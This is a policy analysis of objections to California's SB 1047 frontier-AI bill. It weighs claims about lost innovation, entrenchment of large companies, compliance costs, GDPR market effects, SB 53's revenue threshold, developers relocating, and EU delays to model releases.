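The most famous objection, lost innovation, is a jeopardy claim. Someone can believe that SB 1047 would have both slowed AI development in California and prevented catastrophes. Slower development might even have helped prevent them. Few of the letters weigh the lost innovation against the added safety. a16z comes closest, by calling the benefits "essentially nil".

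In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), Wiener called safety and innovation the bill's "dual goals". If that is right, slowing innovation would defeat half the bill's purpose, which supports his opponents' claim that it would backfire. But most of the duties in the bill concerned critical harms, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described its purpose as reducing the risk of catastrophe. Lost innovation is therefore a drawback of the bill, possibly a large one, rather than evidence that it would backfire.

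### When entrenchment is perverse

Several opponents said the bill would entrench the largest companies. On an a16z podcast, the investor Anjney Midha called it a "regressive tax" on innovation and "blatant regulatory capture", meaning that regulated companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large companies could afford the lawyers and lobbyists but small ones could not.

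This complaint about competition is a jeopardy claim, but it becomes a perversity claim if the bill also aimed to spread power more widely, and there is some evidence that it did. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to the House Democrats, the bill's supporters named protecting startups and the open-source ecosystem as "one of the goals". The plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster, suggests the same aim, though a later coalition complained in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* that amendments had reduced it to "a mere feasibility study". If spreading power was a secondary aim, the bill might have worked against it while still advancing its main one.

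The entrenchment claim is also a perversity claim if concentration itself makes catastrophes more likely. Howard's argument about "single points of failure" is of this kind. If everyone depends on three or four models, a flaw in one of them could do damage everywhere at once. He didn't estimate the added risk, and concentration could also reduce risk, because a government can watch four developers more closely than forty. Most of those who complained about entrenchment assumed, without arguing for it, that a concentrated market would be more dangerous.

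### The claim about safety research

The clearest perversity claim in the letters is a single sentence in the June coalition's letter. The signatories wrote that open-source AI had played "an essential role in interpretability and safety research", and that limiting access to future open models could undermine progress in both. (Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a model as it produces an answer.) This counts as a perversity claim without redefining the bill's purpose, because safety research is meant to prevent the same harms as the bill.

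The claim holds only if three things are true. The bill would have to lead developers to withhold weights they would otherwise have published. Researchers would have to be unable to do the same work on older open models or through special access to closed ones. The lost research would also have to matter more for safety than everything the bill achieved through testing, audits and protection against theft. The coalition asserted the first, gave no evidence for the other two, and conceded that the bill "would not ban any existing open-source model". Its letter described a loss that would offset some of the bill's safety benefits, but gave no reason to think the loss would exceed them.

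Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-model sharing platform Hugging Face, criticized the bill more carefully in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate* (Goldman, 2024). He thought its aim of making developers accountable was in line with Hugging Face's earlier positions. But he worried that it overlooked models trained by public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers, which he considered indispensable for understanding the technology and regulating it well.

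### What opponents got wrong

Two days before the veto, the Brookings Institution, a think tank, published *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), a commentary on how opponents had misdescribed the bill. It discusses the level of confidence the bill required, perjury, the shutdown rule and whom the bill covered.

Critics repeatedly said that a developer would have to prove or guarantee that its model could never cause a catastrophe. This would have been "virtually impossible", as researchers at Caltech said, but the bill did not require it. When they wrote, the standard was "reasonable assurance", which the text expressly distinguished from full or practical certainty. The June coalition's complaint about guarantees was similarly flawed, because the exemption it objected to was optional. A developer that could not rule out dangerous capabilities could still train the model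 by taking on the bill's other duties. Brookings thinks the misreading probably contributed to the switch to "reasonable care", which it expected to mean less rigour about safety and more legal certainty.

The jail claim was wrong as well. Under California law, people commit perjury only if they wilfully state something they know to be false, so developers who failed to foresee a misuse of their model would have committed no crime. a16z's lawyers made a better argument, that executives would have to swear to judgements about uncertain risks and an aggressive prosecutor might later call an omission deliberate. This concern was reasonable until the legislature removed the perjury clause in August.

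According to Brookings, perhaps the most widespread error about the bill was the claim that it applied to startups and academics. Li wrote about its effect on "budding coders", although a covered model had to cost more than $100 million to train. She also wrote that the thresholds were for computing power "or" cost, but a new model had to exceed both. a16z replied that many AI startups had raised well over $100 million, but the bill counted the cost of training one model, not the money a company had raised. The firm also warned that three models already exceeded the threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. That threshold applied to fine-tuning a covered model, while the three it named, among them Llama 3.1 and probably GPT-4, had reached it by training from scratch.

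Brookings is rightly more forgiving of the critics' claims about the shutdown rule. The June amendments limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but another clause still applied it to "a covered model" without that limit. Li and a16z therefore had a basis in the text for saying that the rule threatened open models. Lawmakers fixed the clause in August.

Wiener was not always accurate either. On 1 July he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer had neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe had followed. An amendment that Anthropic had asked for made this roughly true seven weeks later, in August.

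### Objections that survive an accurate reading

A narrower form of the objection about open models remains. The final shutdown duty did not reach downloaded copies, but a developer still had to take reasonable care before releasing a model. Brookings reports that a determined person could strip the safeguards from leading open models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A jury might therefore find it unreasonable to publish the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities, and a cautious company might withhold them. Startups and researchers not covered by the bill would then lose models they relied on. Wiener replied that he strongly supported open source and had amended the bill to protect it. Brookings adds that developers already owe reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, so the bill mattered here only where it required more.

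Ng's complaint about vagueness also outlasted the amendments. He imagined a developer releasing a model with safeguards that seem adequate, and a jury deciding years later, after opinion has shifted, that they were not. Courts have applied "reasonable care" for centuries, as Brookings points out, but never to frontier models. In *Dear Fei-Fei*, Marcus replied to Li that developers would only have to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms, not predict every use of a model. That answers her version of the objection, but a developer could still be unsure which safeguards a jury would accept.

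Chilson's prediction that safety practice would freeze fits the bill's final text better than earlier versions, because under the final text a court would have compared a developer's safety protocol with those of its competitors. But the court would also have considered how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, so a company that tried a new method and documented it well would have had evidence in its favor. The effect Chilson described is possible, but he gave no reason to think it would outweigh the benefit of bringing careless developers up to the common standard.

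The June coalition was right that the thresholds would become outdated. As computation gets cheaper, a company might spend $100 million on a model and be covered by the law, while a rival that later trained an equally powerful model for less would not be. a16z drew the opposite conclusion from falling prices and expected the law to cover more and more startups. The coalition had the better argument about new models, because the law covered them only if they exceeded both the cost and computation thresholds. a16z had a point about fine-tuning, which had no cost threshold until the August amendments added one of $10 million.

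Wiener answered the complaint about bias and deepfakes by saying that other bills dealt with them. In his letter to Lofgren, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024), he listed nine such bills and noted that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 opposed those too. He partly agreed with OpenAI that Congress should act, but he did not expect it to. His office also pointed out in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024) that OpenAI had not criticised "a single provision" of the bill.

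He rejected the prediction that developers would leave. He said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, so a company that moved to Texas would still be covered unless it also gave up its Californian customers. a16z replied that the bill's text did not limit its coverage to developers doing business in California, and that developers could escape the law by moving. In the same letter, a16z argued that the bill was unconstitutional because it burdened interstate commerce too heavily. That argument is harder to defend if developers can escape the law by leaving the state.

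## Do safety rules for frontier AI entrench the largest companies?

A safety law can entrench large companies if complying costs about the same whatever a company's size. Many opponents of SB 1047 expected this, although the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train or more than $10 million to fine-tune. This effect would probably have been small. Rough estimates of compliance costs for similar rules come to no more than about 2 percent of the cost of training the cheapest covered model. Opponents had a better argument about startups that build on other companies' models, because the bill's thresholds did not protect the supply of those models.

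### How a fixed cost favours large companies

Suppose a law requires every developer to write a safety protocol, test its models and hire an auditor. A lawyer needs about as long to read the law for a small company as for a large one, and the small company's protocol will be nearly as long. The large company can spread these costs over far more revenue. The small one has to raise its prices or accept a lower profit, so some founders decide not to enter the market, and some small companies close or sell to bigger ones. The remaining companies then face less competition.

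Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future*, a law review article that opposes most technology-specific legislation, gives a recent example. After Mississippi passed a law requiring social media platforms to verify their users' ages, Bluesky, a small competitor of the major platforms, stopped operating in the state, and Mastodon, another small network, said it did not have the means to comply. The article also warns of regulatory capture, drawing on the economists George Stigler and Mancur Olson. Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it run for their own benefit. Olson explained that the public rarely stops them because a few companies with a lot at stake will organise and lobby, while millions of people who each lose a little will not.

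Frontier AI laws, unlike Mississippi's, exempt most small companies. To see how much this matters, suppose compliance costs $2 million per model (an invented figure), whoever trains it.

| Developer | Cost of training run | Cost of compliance | Compliance as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | $1 billion | $2 million | 0.2 percent |
| New frontier developer | Just over $100 million | $2 million | 2 percent |
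| Startup below the threshold | $20 million | None | None |

As a share of spending, compliance costs the new frontier developer ten times what it costs the large company, a disadvantage of 1.8 percentage points. Whether that keeps the developer out of the market depends on the profit it expects. Compliance costs it $2 million, so it will go ahead if it expects to make $15 million on the model before that cost, but not if it expects to make $1 million. The law therefore deters only projects with expected profits too small to cover compliance.

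The startup pays nothing, whereas without a threshold it would have paid 10 percent. The exemption removes the worst of the problem but creates a smaller one: some developers might keep their models just small enough to stay exempt. A company planning to spend $101 million on training, for example, could save $2 million by spending $99 million instead.

This argument depends on compliance costing $2 million. If it cost $20 million, the new developer would lose a fifth of its training budget and the large company only a fiftieth, and the objection would be serious.

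Some of SB 1047's costs would have been higher for larger developers. The maximum penalty for a first violation would have been about $10 million for the new developer in the example and $100 million for the large company. It is less clear whether liability for damages would have hurt small or large developers more. A claim over a catastrophe could bankrupt a young company where a large one would survive, and that risk might frighten investors. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so one with few assets has less to lose from a claim for billions.

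### Startups that build on other companies' models

A compute threshold exempts a startup but not the company whose model it uses. Many startups cannot afford to train a large model, so they adapt an open-weight one, such as Meta's Llama. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), opponents feared that Meta would stop publishing its models to avoid liability for what other people did with them.

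A startup in that position would have to pay a company like OpenAI or Google for access to a model. It would depend on that company's prices and terms of use, and might be competing with it for the same customers. The large developers would gain even though the startup had no compliance costs. The size of compliance costs hardly matters to this argument, because a developer might still withhold its weights over liability even if a protocol and an audit were free.

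Startups, however, would still have had every open model already in circulation, so opponents overstated the harm when they suggested that startups would be left with nothing. Startups would have fallen behind gradually, as those models aged and new closed ones improved. How far behind would have depended on how many developers stopped publishing weights and whether others, including foreign ones, released open models in their place.

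### What compliance costs

People who wrote about SB 1047's costs to developers mostly described them without giving figures. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought the costs for startups training large models would not be "exorbitant". The state chamber of commerce publicised a study by the consultancy Encina Advisors, which predicted that much of California's AI industry would close or leave. CalChamber Alert's *AI Models Bill Will Hurt Economy, State Industry Leadership, Study Concludes* (2024) summarises the figures behind that prediction, such as the $1.86 billion in state income tax that one AI-related sector generated in 2023. That figure shows how much California could lose if the whole sector disappeared, but it doesn't measure the cost of writing a protocol or hiring an auditor.

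Anthropic already had a safety policy similar to the protocols in SB 1047, and had applied it to two major product launches. In a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) called the policy a reasonable burden for a company able to train a $100 million model. But the letter also shows why the burden is heavier for a newcomer. Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting the policy, and its first use exposed many ambiguities. A startup's founders have less time to spare. They could, however, use other companies' policies as models, because 16 companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that May to publish similar ones, and the bill would have required covered developers to publish theirs.

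The most detailed estimate comes from Europe. *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, a think tank that wanted stricter rules, estimates the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, which were tougher than the other versions then under negotiation. It assumes that a developer would need five extra staff for at least three months, at San Francisco salaries, along with outside evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. Its components add up to about €820,000 for a model trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10^26. The cost of compliance rises by about 70 percent between the two, while the total investment in the model rises nearly 33-fold, from €61 million to €2 billion, so compliance falls from 1.34 percent of the investment to 0.07 percent.

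The fixed-cost argument predicts this pattern, but the percentages depend on what counts as investment. The Future Society included the full price of the chips, which a developer can reuse. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of a training run with 10^26 operations at around $100 million. €1.4 million is about 1.5 percent of that, which is still small but no longer negligible, and some twenty times The Future Society's figure.

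American estimates measure the burden of compliance in hours of paperwork. Under President Biden, the federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers of the most advanced models report to it every quarter. It expected reporting to take up to 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, notes that several trade associations thought this estimate much too low. He distrusts official estimates in general. Federal auditors who reviewed 200 of them in 2018 found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

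Rinehart asked language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours compliance would take. For the federal rule, ChatGPT's estimate was 280 hours, Grok's 380 and Claude's 1,140, a fourfold spread that gives little confidence in the method. He later applied it to New York's RAISE Act for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, and got between 1,070 and 2,810 hours for the first year. The upper figure is somewhat more than one full-time job. At $101 an hour, the rate he cites elsewhere for lawyers, it would cost about $280,000, less than 0.3 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run.

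Public estimates for the laws now in force are scarcer. For SB 53, the California Legislature calculated that enforcement would cost the state's Department of Justice a few million dollars a year, but taxpayers bear that cost. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act, contains no estimate. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* quotes only the code's remark that dealing with systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The article also cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. That estimate is for "high-risk" systems, a separate category in the AI Act that covers uses such as hiring, so it is a poor guide to the cost of complying with the code.

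None of these estimates includes delayed releases or lawsuits, either of which could cost more than the paperwork. Complying with SB 1047 might have cost several times more than the estimates suggest, because the bill called for yearly audits and an untested standard of care. The cost would have had to be more than ten times the estimates to reach $20 million.

### What happened after the GDPR

The best evidence on whether a technology law favours large companies comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the suppliers that websites use to sell advertising, host content and measure their audiences. These suppliers process visitors' personal data, so the law gave websites a reason to use fewer of them.

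Throughout 2018, the researchers repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites from Europe, North America and the rest of the world, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted. They used a connection that made them look like a user in France. The GDPR became enforceable on 25 May. A week later, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a drop of about 15 percent.

To see whether large suppliers had gained from this, they used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the standard measure of market concentration. It is calculated by squaring each supplier's percentage market share and adding up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and four companies with equal shares score 4 × 25², or 2,500. For all web suppliers together, the index rose from 146 to 171, or 17 percent, within a week of the deadline.

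| Market | Change in concentration after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| All suppliers | +17.3 percent | +0.6 percent |
| Advertising | +25.3 percent | +6.3 percent |
| Hosting | +2.3 percent | −1.5 percent |
| Audience measurement | +5.8 percent | −0.2 percent |
| Social media | +3.8 percent | −3.6 percent |

The overall scores look low partly because the index treats each of Google's services as a separate supplier. Together, those services accounted for 28.8 percent of all links between websites and suppliers before the deadline and 31.9 percent a week after it. Without Google and Facebook, concentration would have fallen by 6 percent. Websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 percent of the time. Google and Facebook ended up with a larger share of a smaller market, but they lost customers too. The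 proportion of sites using Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78 to 72 percent.

A second team found much the same result with different data. In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect until six months after. All suppliers lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Even websites not subject to the law used fewer suppliers.

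By the end of 2018, overall concentration had returned to its original level, and only advertising remained noticeably more concentrated. Johnson and colleagues warn against reading too much into this recovery, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and the researchers had no comparable group of unaffected sites to show what would have happened without the law. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old suppliers because they saw no enforcement. If so, strict enforcement might have made the concentration last. The study tracks market shares, not prices, so it does not show whether Google used its stronger position to charge more.

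These findings make it plausible that an AI law could favour large companies, but they are an imperfect guide to how much. The GDPR applies to nearly every business that handles Europeans' personal data, including tiny ones, whereas a frontier AI law covers only a handful of developers, all large by ordinary standards, and exempts their small competitors. If the GDPR had exempted all but the biggest suppliers, websites would have had a legal reason to prefer the small ones.

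The mechanism was also different. Small suppliers lost ground because websites dropped them, perhaps trusting a big company to comply or finding its product better. Johnson and colleagues did not find that small suppliers had been unable to afford compliance. The same thing would happen in AI only if business customers dropped lesser-known developers out of fear for their own legal position. SB 1047 gave them little reason to do so, since it put the duties on the developer and did not let the developer pass on its liability by contract. The closest GDPR evidence on new companies entering the market is in other work that Johnson and colleagues cite, which found that venture capital investment in EU technology companies was lower after the law.

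### Who was developing frontier models

Frontier AI was concentrated in a few companies before any of these laws applied to it. At the end of 2023, The Future Society counted six private companies that had trained a model with more than 10^24 operations, and at most two had passed 10^25. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) attributed the most powerful models to "a handful of companies". By early 2025, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, fewer than ten developers had passed 1.5 × 10^25.

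The membership was changing, though. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, named eight companies with notable frontier models in March 2025. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been among the six in 2023. Of the other five, Alibaba, Meta and Tencent were large companies whose other businesses could pay for the computation, while DeepSeek and xAI were young companies. The two lists use different criteria, so the comparison is loose, but it shows that newcomers could still reach the frontier.

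The main obstacle for newcomers was the cost of training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives estimates of $50,000 for GPT-2, $2.1 million for GPT-3 and $41 million for GPT-4. It also quotes a prediction by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models trained in 2024 would cost on the order of $1 billion, and the next generation more like $10 billion. If training costs rise tenfold and compliance stays at $2 million, compliance falls to about a tenth of its previous share of the money a newcomer has to raise.

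AI startups in the San Francisco Bay Area raised an estimated $27.4 billion in 2023, more than half of the world total, according to CalChamber Alert. But most AI startups build products on other companies' models, so this funding is only weak evidence of competition among frontier developers.

All these counts date from before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so they are useful as a baseline but cannot show whether the law has reduced entry. A count of ten frontier developers after 2026 would not be evidence that the law kept the number small, because it was no larger before. A proper test would compare how many companies first trained a model above 10^26 operations in the years before and after the law. With so few companies, one or two arrivals or failures could easily change the result.

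### Which companies opposed the bill

Most large companies didn't welcome SB 1047, though one might have expected them to if it would have shielded them from competition. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did trade associations for the industry's biggest companies. Bloomberg Law reports that these associations came out against it as soon as Wiener introduced it, months before many startups began to organise. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the bill premature and asked the governor to veto it. Some small companies supported it. *Landmark bill aimed at reducing AI's potentially catastrophic danger* (Brice, 2024) lists several AI startups among the supporters, along with Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion.

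Anthropic first tried to change the bill. On 23 July 2024 it told the Assembly that it did not support the bill as written but would support it if legislators accepted all its amendments. It wanted the state not to prescribe what a safety protocol should contain, and to penalise developers mainly after a catastrophe had happened. Legislators accepted many of the amendments and rejected others, including a longer deadline for reporting incidents and narrower protection for whistleblowers.

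On 21 August, Amodei wrote to Newsom that Anthropic thought the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). The company expected the bill to affect it and other large developers "while largely exempting smaller players". Its remaining worries were about enforcement. The Attorney General could still seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and if officials handled the state's binding rules for auditors badly, the rules might draw audits away from the most important safety questions.

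The companies' opposition is some evidence that the bill would not have benefited them overall, but it doesn't show whether the bill would have entrenched them. A large company might expect a law to cost it $50 million in compliance and legal risk, and to earn it $20 million by weakening its competitors. It would oppose the law because it expected a net loss, even though the law would entrench it. Companies also had their own motives. Meta published its models' weights, so it had more reason than most to worry about what other people did with them. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of state ones, and by 2026 it was asking for a stronger law.

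Capture might also happen later, while legislators are amending the bill. Anthropic's requests are a good test of this, since the company won many of them. A company trying to burden its rivals would presumably ask for wider coverage and more paperwork, but Anthropic asked for narrower coverage and less paperwork. It wanted to remove the proposed Frontier Model Division, partly because the new regulator might harm startups and independent developers, and to let the state raise the thresholds so that the law covered fewer models. For fine-tuning, it proposed a floor of $10 million or a tenth of the original model's cost, whichever was greater, which would have spared smaller companies even more than the final text did.

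One successful request does fit the theory of capture. Anthropic argued that the duty to publish uniform prices had nothing to do with catastrophes and could have unintended effects on the market, and legislators deleted it at the company's request. That duty might have stopped cloud companies and developers from giving better terms to big customers than to startups. The deletion may have been sensible, but it removed one of the few parts of the bill that could have helped small companies directly.

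Large companies' trade groups also opposed later, lighter laws. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed SB 53. Tech Brew (2025) reported that venture capital firms and industry groups were lobbying against New York's RAISE Act, and Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* found that one industry campaign group had spent at least $300,000 fighting AI regulation in the state that year. The trade groups' opposition to SB 1047 is therefore weaker evidence about whether the bill favoured incumbents, because a group that opposes most AI bills would probably have opposed this one either way.

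### Does SB 53's revenue threshold answer the objection?

Legislators added a revenue threshold to SB 53 in response to concerns about small companies. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed setting it at $100 million to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By September legislators had raised it to $500 million and removed the bill's audit requirements. In its September analysis, the committee connected these changes with opponents' concerns.

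The cost looks trivial for a company with revenue just above $500 million. It would spend about 0.06 percent of its revenue if compliance took 2,810 hours, Rinehart's highest estimate for New York's law, at $101 an hour, and about 0.3 percent if compliance cost the €1.4 million of the European estimate. Besides filing the short report on each new model, smaller frontier developers must follow the rules on reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers (California Legislature, 2025). The costs of these duties are mostly occasional, and they fall only on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

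Laws in more states could add to developers' fixed costs. California, New York and Illinois all have frontier AI laws, and if each required its own kind of report, a developer would have to prepare three. New York has avoided some of this duplication by replacing its compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. But its reporting deadlines still differ from California's, and developers pay fees to fund its new oversight office, as the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains.

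Disclosure might even help newcomers. Bommasani and colleagues argue that greater transparency can promote competition as well as accountability. A business choosing between a famous developer and an unknown one can judge them by little except reputation, and published safety tests would give the unknown developer a way to show that its models are safe. Two of the report's contributors, Fei-Fei Li and Joseph Gonzalez, had opposed SB 1047. Rinehart, at AEI, had warned about the cost of disclosure laws, but AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by another of its writers, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point".

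Startups that depend on other companies' open models benefit because SB 53 imposes no duty of care of its own. A developer that publishes its weights has to disclose how it manages the risks, but the law does not make it liable for what a stranger does with a copy. That removes most of the reason opponents gave for expecting companies like Meta to close their models. The revenue threshold does not help these startups, because the companies that publish the models may well earn more than $500 million.

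The threshold therefore resolves most of the objection about entrenchment, but it also reduces safety somewhat. Revenue is a poor guide to how dangerous a developer's models are. A startup with a billion dollars from investors could train one of the world's most powerful models before it sold anything. SB 1047 would have required the startup to test that model, protect the weights from theft and hire an auditor. Under SB 53, it does not even have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks until its revenue passes $500 million.

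## Do frontier AI rules push development to other states or countries?

By late 2026, there was little sign that frontier AI laws had pushed development out of California or the United States. The state's best-known AI developers were hiring quickly and renting more offices. European regulation had delayed some AI products, but mostly through data protection law, which has little to do with catastrophes. This evidence doesn't rule out that SB 1047 would have driven some developers away, because SB 53 requires much less of them.

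### Four outcomes in one claim

Opponents who said SB 1047 would drive AI elsewhere could mean any of four things, all of which a16z raised in its letter: technology companies leaving California for Texas, developers going abroad, Apple and Meta keeping AI products out of the EU, and Chinese developers catching up with American ones.

| Outcome | When it would make catastrophe more likely |
|---|---|
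| A company moves to another state | It escapes the law and becomes less careful |
| Development moves abroad | Precautions are weaker there, or thieves can steal the weights more easily |
| A company withholds a product from the regulated market | People there lose a protective tool or turn to a less safe substitute |
| Foreign rivals gain because domestic companies slow down | The rivals are less careful, or domestic companies cut corners to stay ahead |

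If a developer moves its head office from San Francisco to Austin, California loses jobs and tax revenue, but the risk of catastrophe stays the same unless the developer also drops some of its precautions. A pathogen designed using a model from Texas would be just as dangerous to Californians as one designed using a model from California. A move abroad could matter more, because American officials would find it harder to learn what the developer was doing or to stop it.

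When a company withholds a product from one market, it still makes the model and sells it elsewhere, so no development moves. Foreign rivals can also gain without any development moving, if a law delays careful developers by a few months and less careful ones win their customers. Someone who cares only about preventing catastrophes should worry most about customers switching to less careful foreign developers and about development moving abroad.

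Some supporters of regulation did worry that it could backfire. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed safety standards, reporting duties and possibly licences for frontier developers in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They warned that such rules "could prove counterproductive" if companies responded by moving to places with lighter ones.

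One proposed remedy for "regulatory flight", in which developers move to avoid rules, is to apply the rules to any model that people in a jurisdiction can use, wherever its developer is. Customers are unlikely to move to get a different model, so developers would have to follow the rules to reach them. Companies sometimes follow Californian or European rules even where they don't have to, which scholars call the California effect or the Brussels effect.

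### Would moving have escaped SB 1047?

Wiener claimed that SB 1047 would apply to any developer with customers in California, wherever it moved. If he was right, the bill was the kind of law that Anderljung and colleagues recommended. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, he added that people had also wrongly predicted an exodus when California passed its data privacy law, but he gave no figures.

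The bill's text was less clear than his letter. The version the California Legislature passed defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model. It didn't mention where the developer was based, where the training took place or whether the developer had customers in California. a16z had pointed out this gap in early August, but legislators never filled it. Read literally, the bill would have covered a company in Paris that had no dealings with anyone in California.

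A court would probably have read the bill more narrowly. a16z cited a legal presumption that a state's laws apply only within its borders, and concluded that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. That seems right for a company that cut all its ties with the state. But a company that trained a model in Texas and sold access to it in San Francisco would still have been releasing the model in California, and the bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained. The company would have had to do most of the testing anyway to know whether it could release the model. It might have avoided some duties that applied before training, such as having a shutdown procedure ready. Newsom vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide the question.

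The bill also made it harder for developers to avoid liability through their corporate structure. Suppose a developer had set up a separate company in Nevada to train its models and had left it with too little money to pay damages. A court could have made the affiliated companies pay if it found that the group had chosen this structure to avoid liability and had acted unreasonably in doing so.

Giving up Californian customers would have been expensive for most developers. Suppose a developer has $1 billion a year in revenue, a tenth of it from California, and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after the cost of serving its customers. (These figures are invented.) Leaving the California market would cost it $30 million a year in profit. If compliance cost $2 million per model, leaving would save money only if the developer released more than 15 covered models a year. At $20 million per model, two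 would be enough. Developers therefore have a financial reason to stay in the market only if compliance is fairly cheap.

A developer with no customers yet would have had less to lose by staying out of California. It could have used investors' money to train a powerful model in another state and put off selling in California indefinitely. The law would not have applied to that developer, although its model could still have caused a catastrophe that reached California.

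Since then, the frontier AI laws in New York and Illinois have made moving less useful. A company could still avoid these laws by moving to Texas, but only if it gave up its customers in California, New York and Illinois.

### What European rules did to product releases

In the summer of 2024, a16z cited news that Apple and Meta would keep some AI products out of the EU. It took this as a warning about California, and noted that SB 1047's definition of AI resembled the one in the EU's AI Act. But according to Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, people cited different laws for different companies: the Digital Markets Act (a competition law for the largest platforms) for Apple, the GDPR for Meta and the AI Act for OpenAI.

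The best evidence on how often this happens comes from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study published in June 2026 by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. The study covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

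| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11 percent | 7 percent |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26 percent | About 15 percent |
| Delay in getting the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days, for one model's web app | None |

Europeans waited 71 days to use Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in a browser. At the time, it ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures models' overall ability. But European software companies could build on the model from the same day as American ones.

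GovAI attributes 56 of 68 cases (82 percent) mainly to regulation and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that was not ready. The 68 seem to count a model twice if it missed both markets, since 11 percent of 375 is about 41 and 7 percent is about 26, which add up to about 67.

Data protection law was the main regulatory obstacle, especially its rules on training models with personal data. Models that handled images, audio or live video faced more difficulty than text-only models. The researchers found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or stopped any release.

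Britain kept data protection rules much like the GDPR when it left the EU, yet the EU had more delays. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. If so, uncertainty about how a law applies can delay a release in one place even when another place has nearly the same law. SB 1047 could have created similar uncertainty, because developers would have waited years for courts to decide what "reasonable care" meant for a frontier model.

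The finding about the AI Act is limited because the act's rules for general-purpose models came into force in August 2025 and covered only ten of the study's 96 months. Regulators could not enforce the rules until August 2026, after the study ended. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports the researchers' warning that enforcement could still create barriers.

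GovAI also calls its judgements about causes tentative. Researchers who rely on public sources depend heavily on what companies choose to say, and a company with an unfinished product may have an incentive to blame regulators. The percentages count releases, so a minor update weighs as much as a flagship model.

Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, every model the four companies released publicly reached both markets without delay, although they offered some specialised models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that delays fell because companies had built up their compliance departments and regulators had explained the rules better. It also reports that US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable and Mythos, and thinks US national security policy may now limit European access more than regulation does.

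Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* quotes John Lidiard, who worked on the study, as saying that policymakers should take delays into account when they design AI rules. That is sensible advice, but a delay makes Europeans wait for a useful product and doesn't move any development elsewhere, so it supports a jeopardy claim about regulation more than a perversity claim.

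Delays to safety tools are a possible exception. Taylor Wessing reports a Meta executive's comment that European regulation "can sometimes slow down the launch of safety and integrity tools". If a safety law delayed a tool that protected people against the harms the law was meant to prevent, the delay would offset some of the law's benefit. But the comment is one company's complaint, and GovAI's figures don't separate safety tools from other releases.

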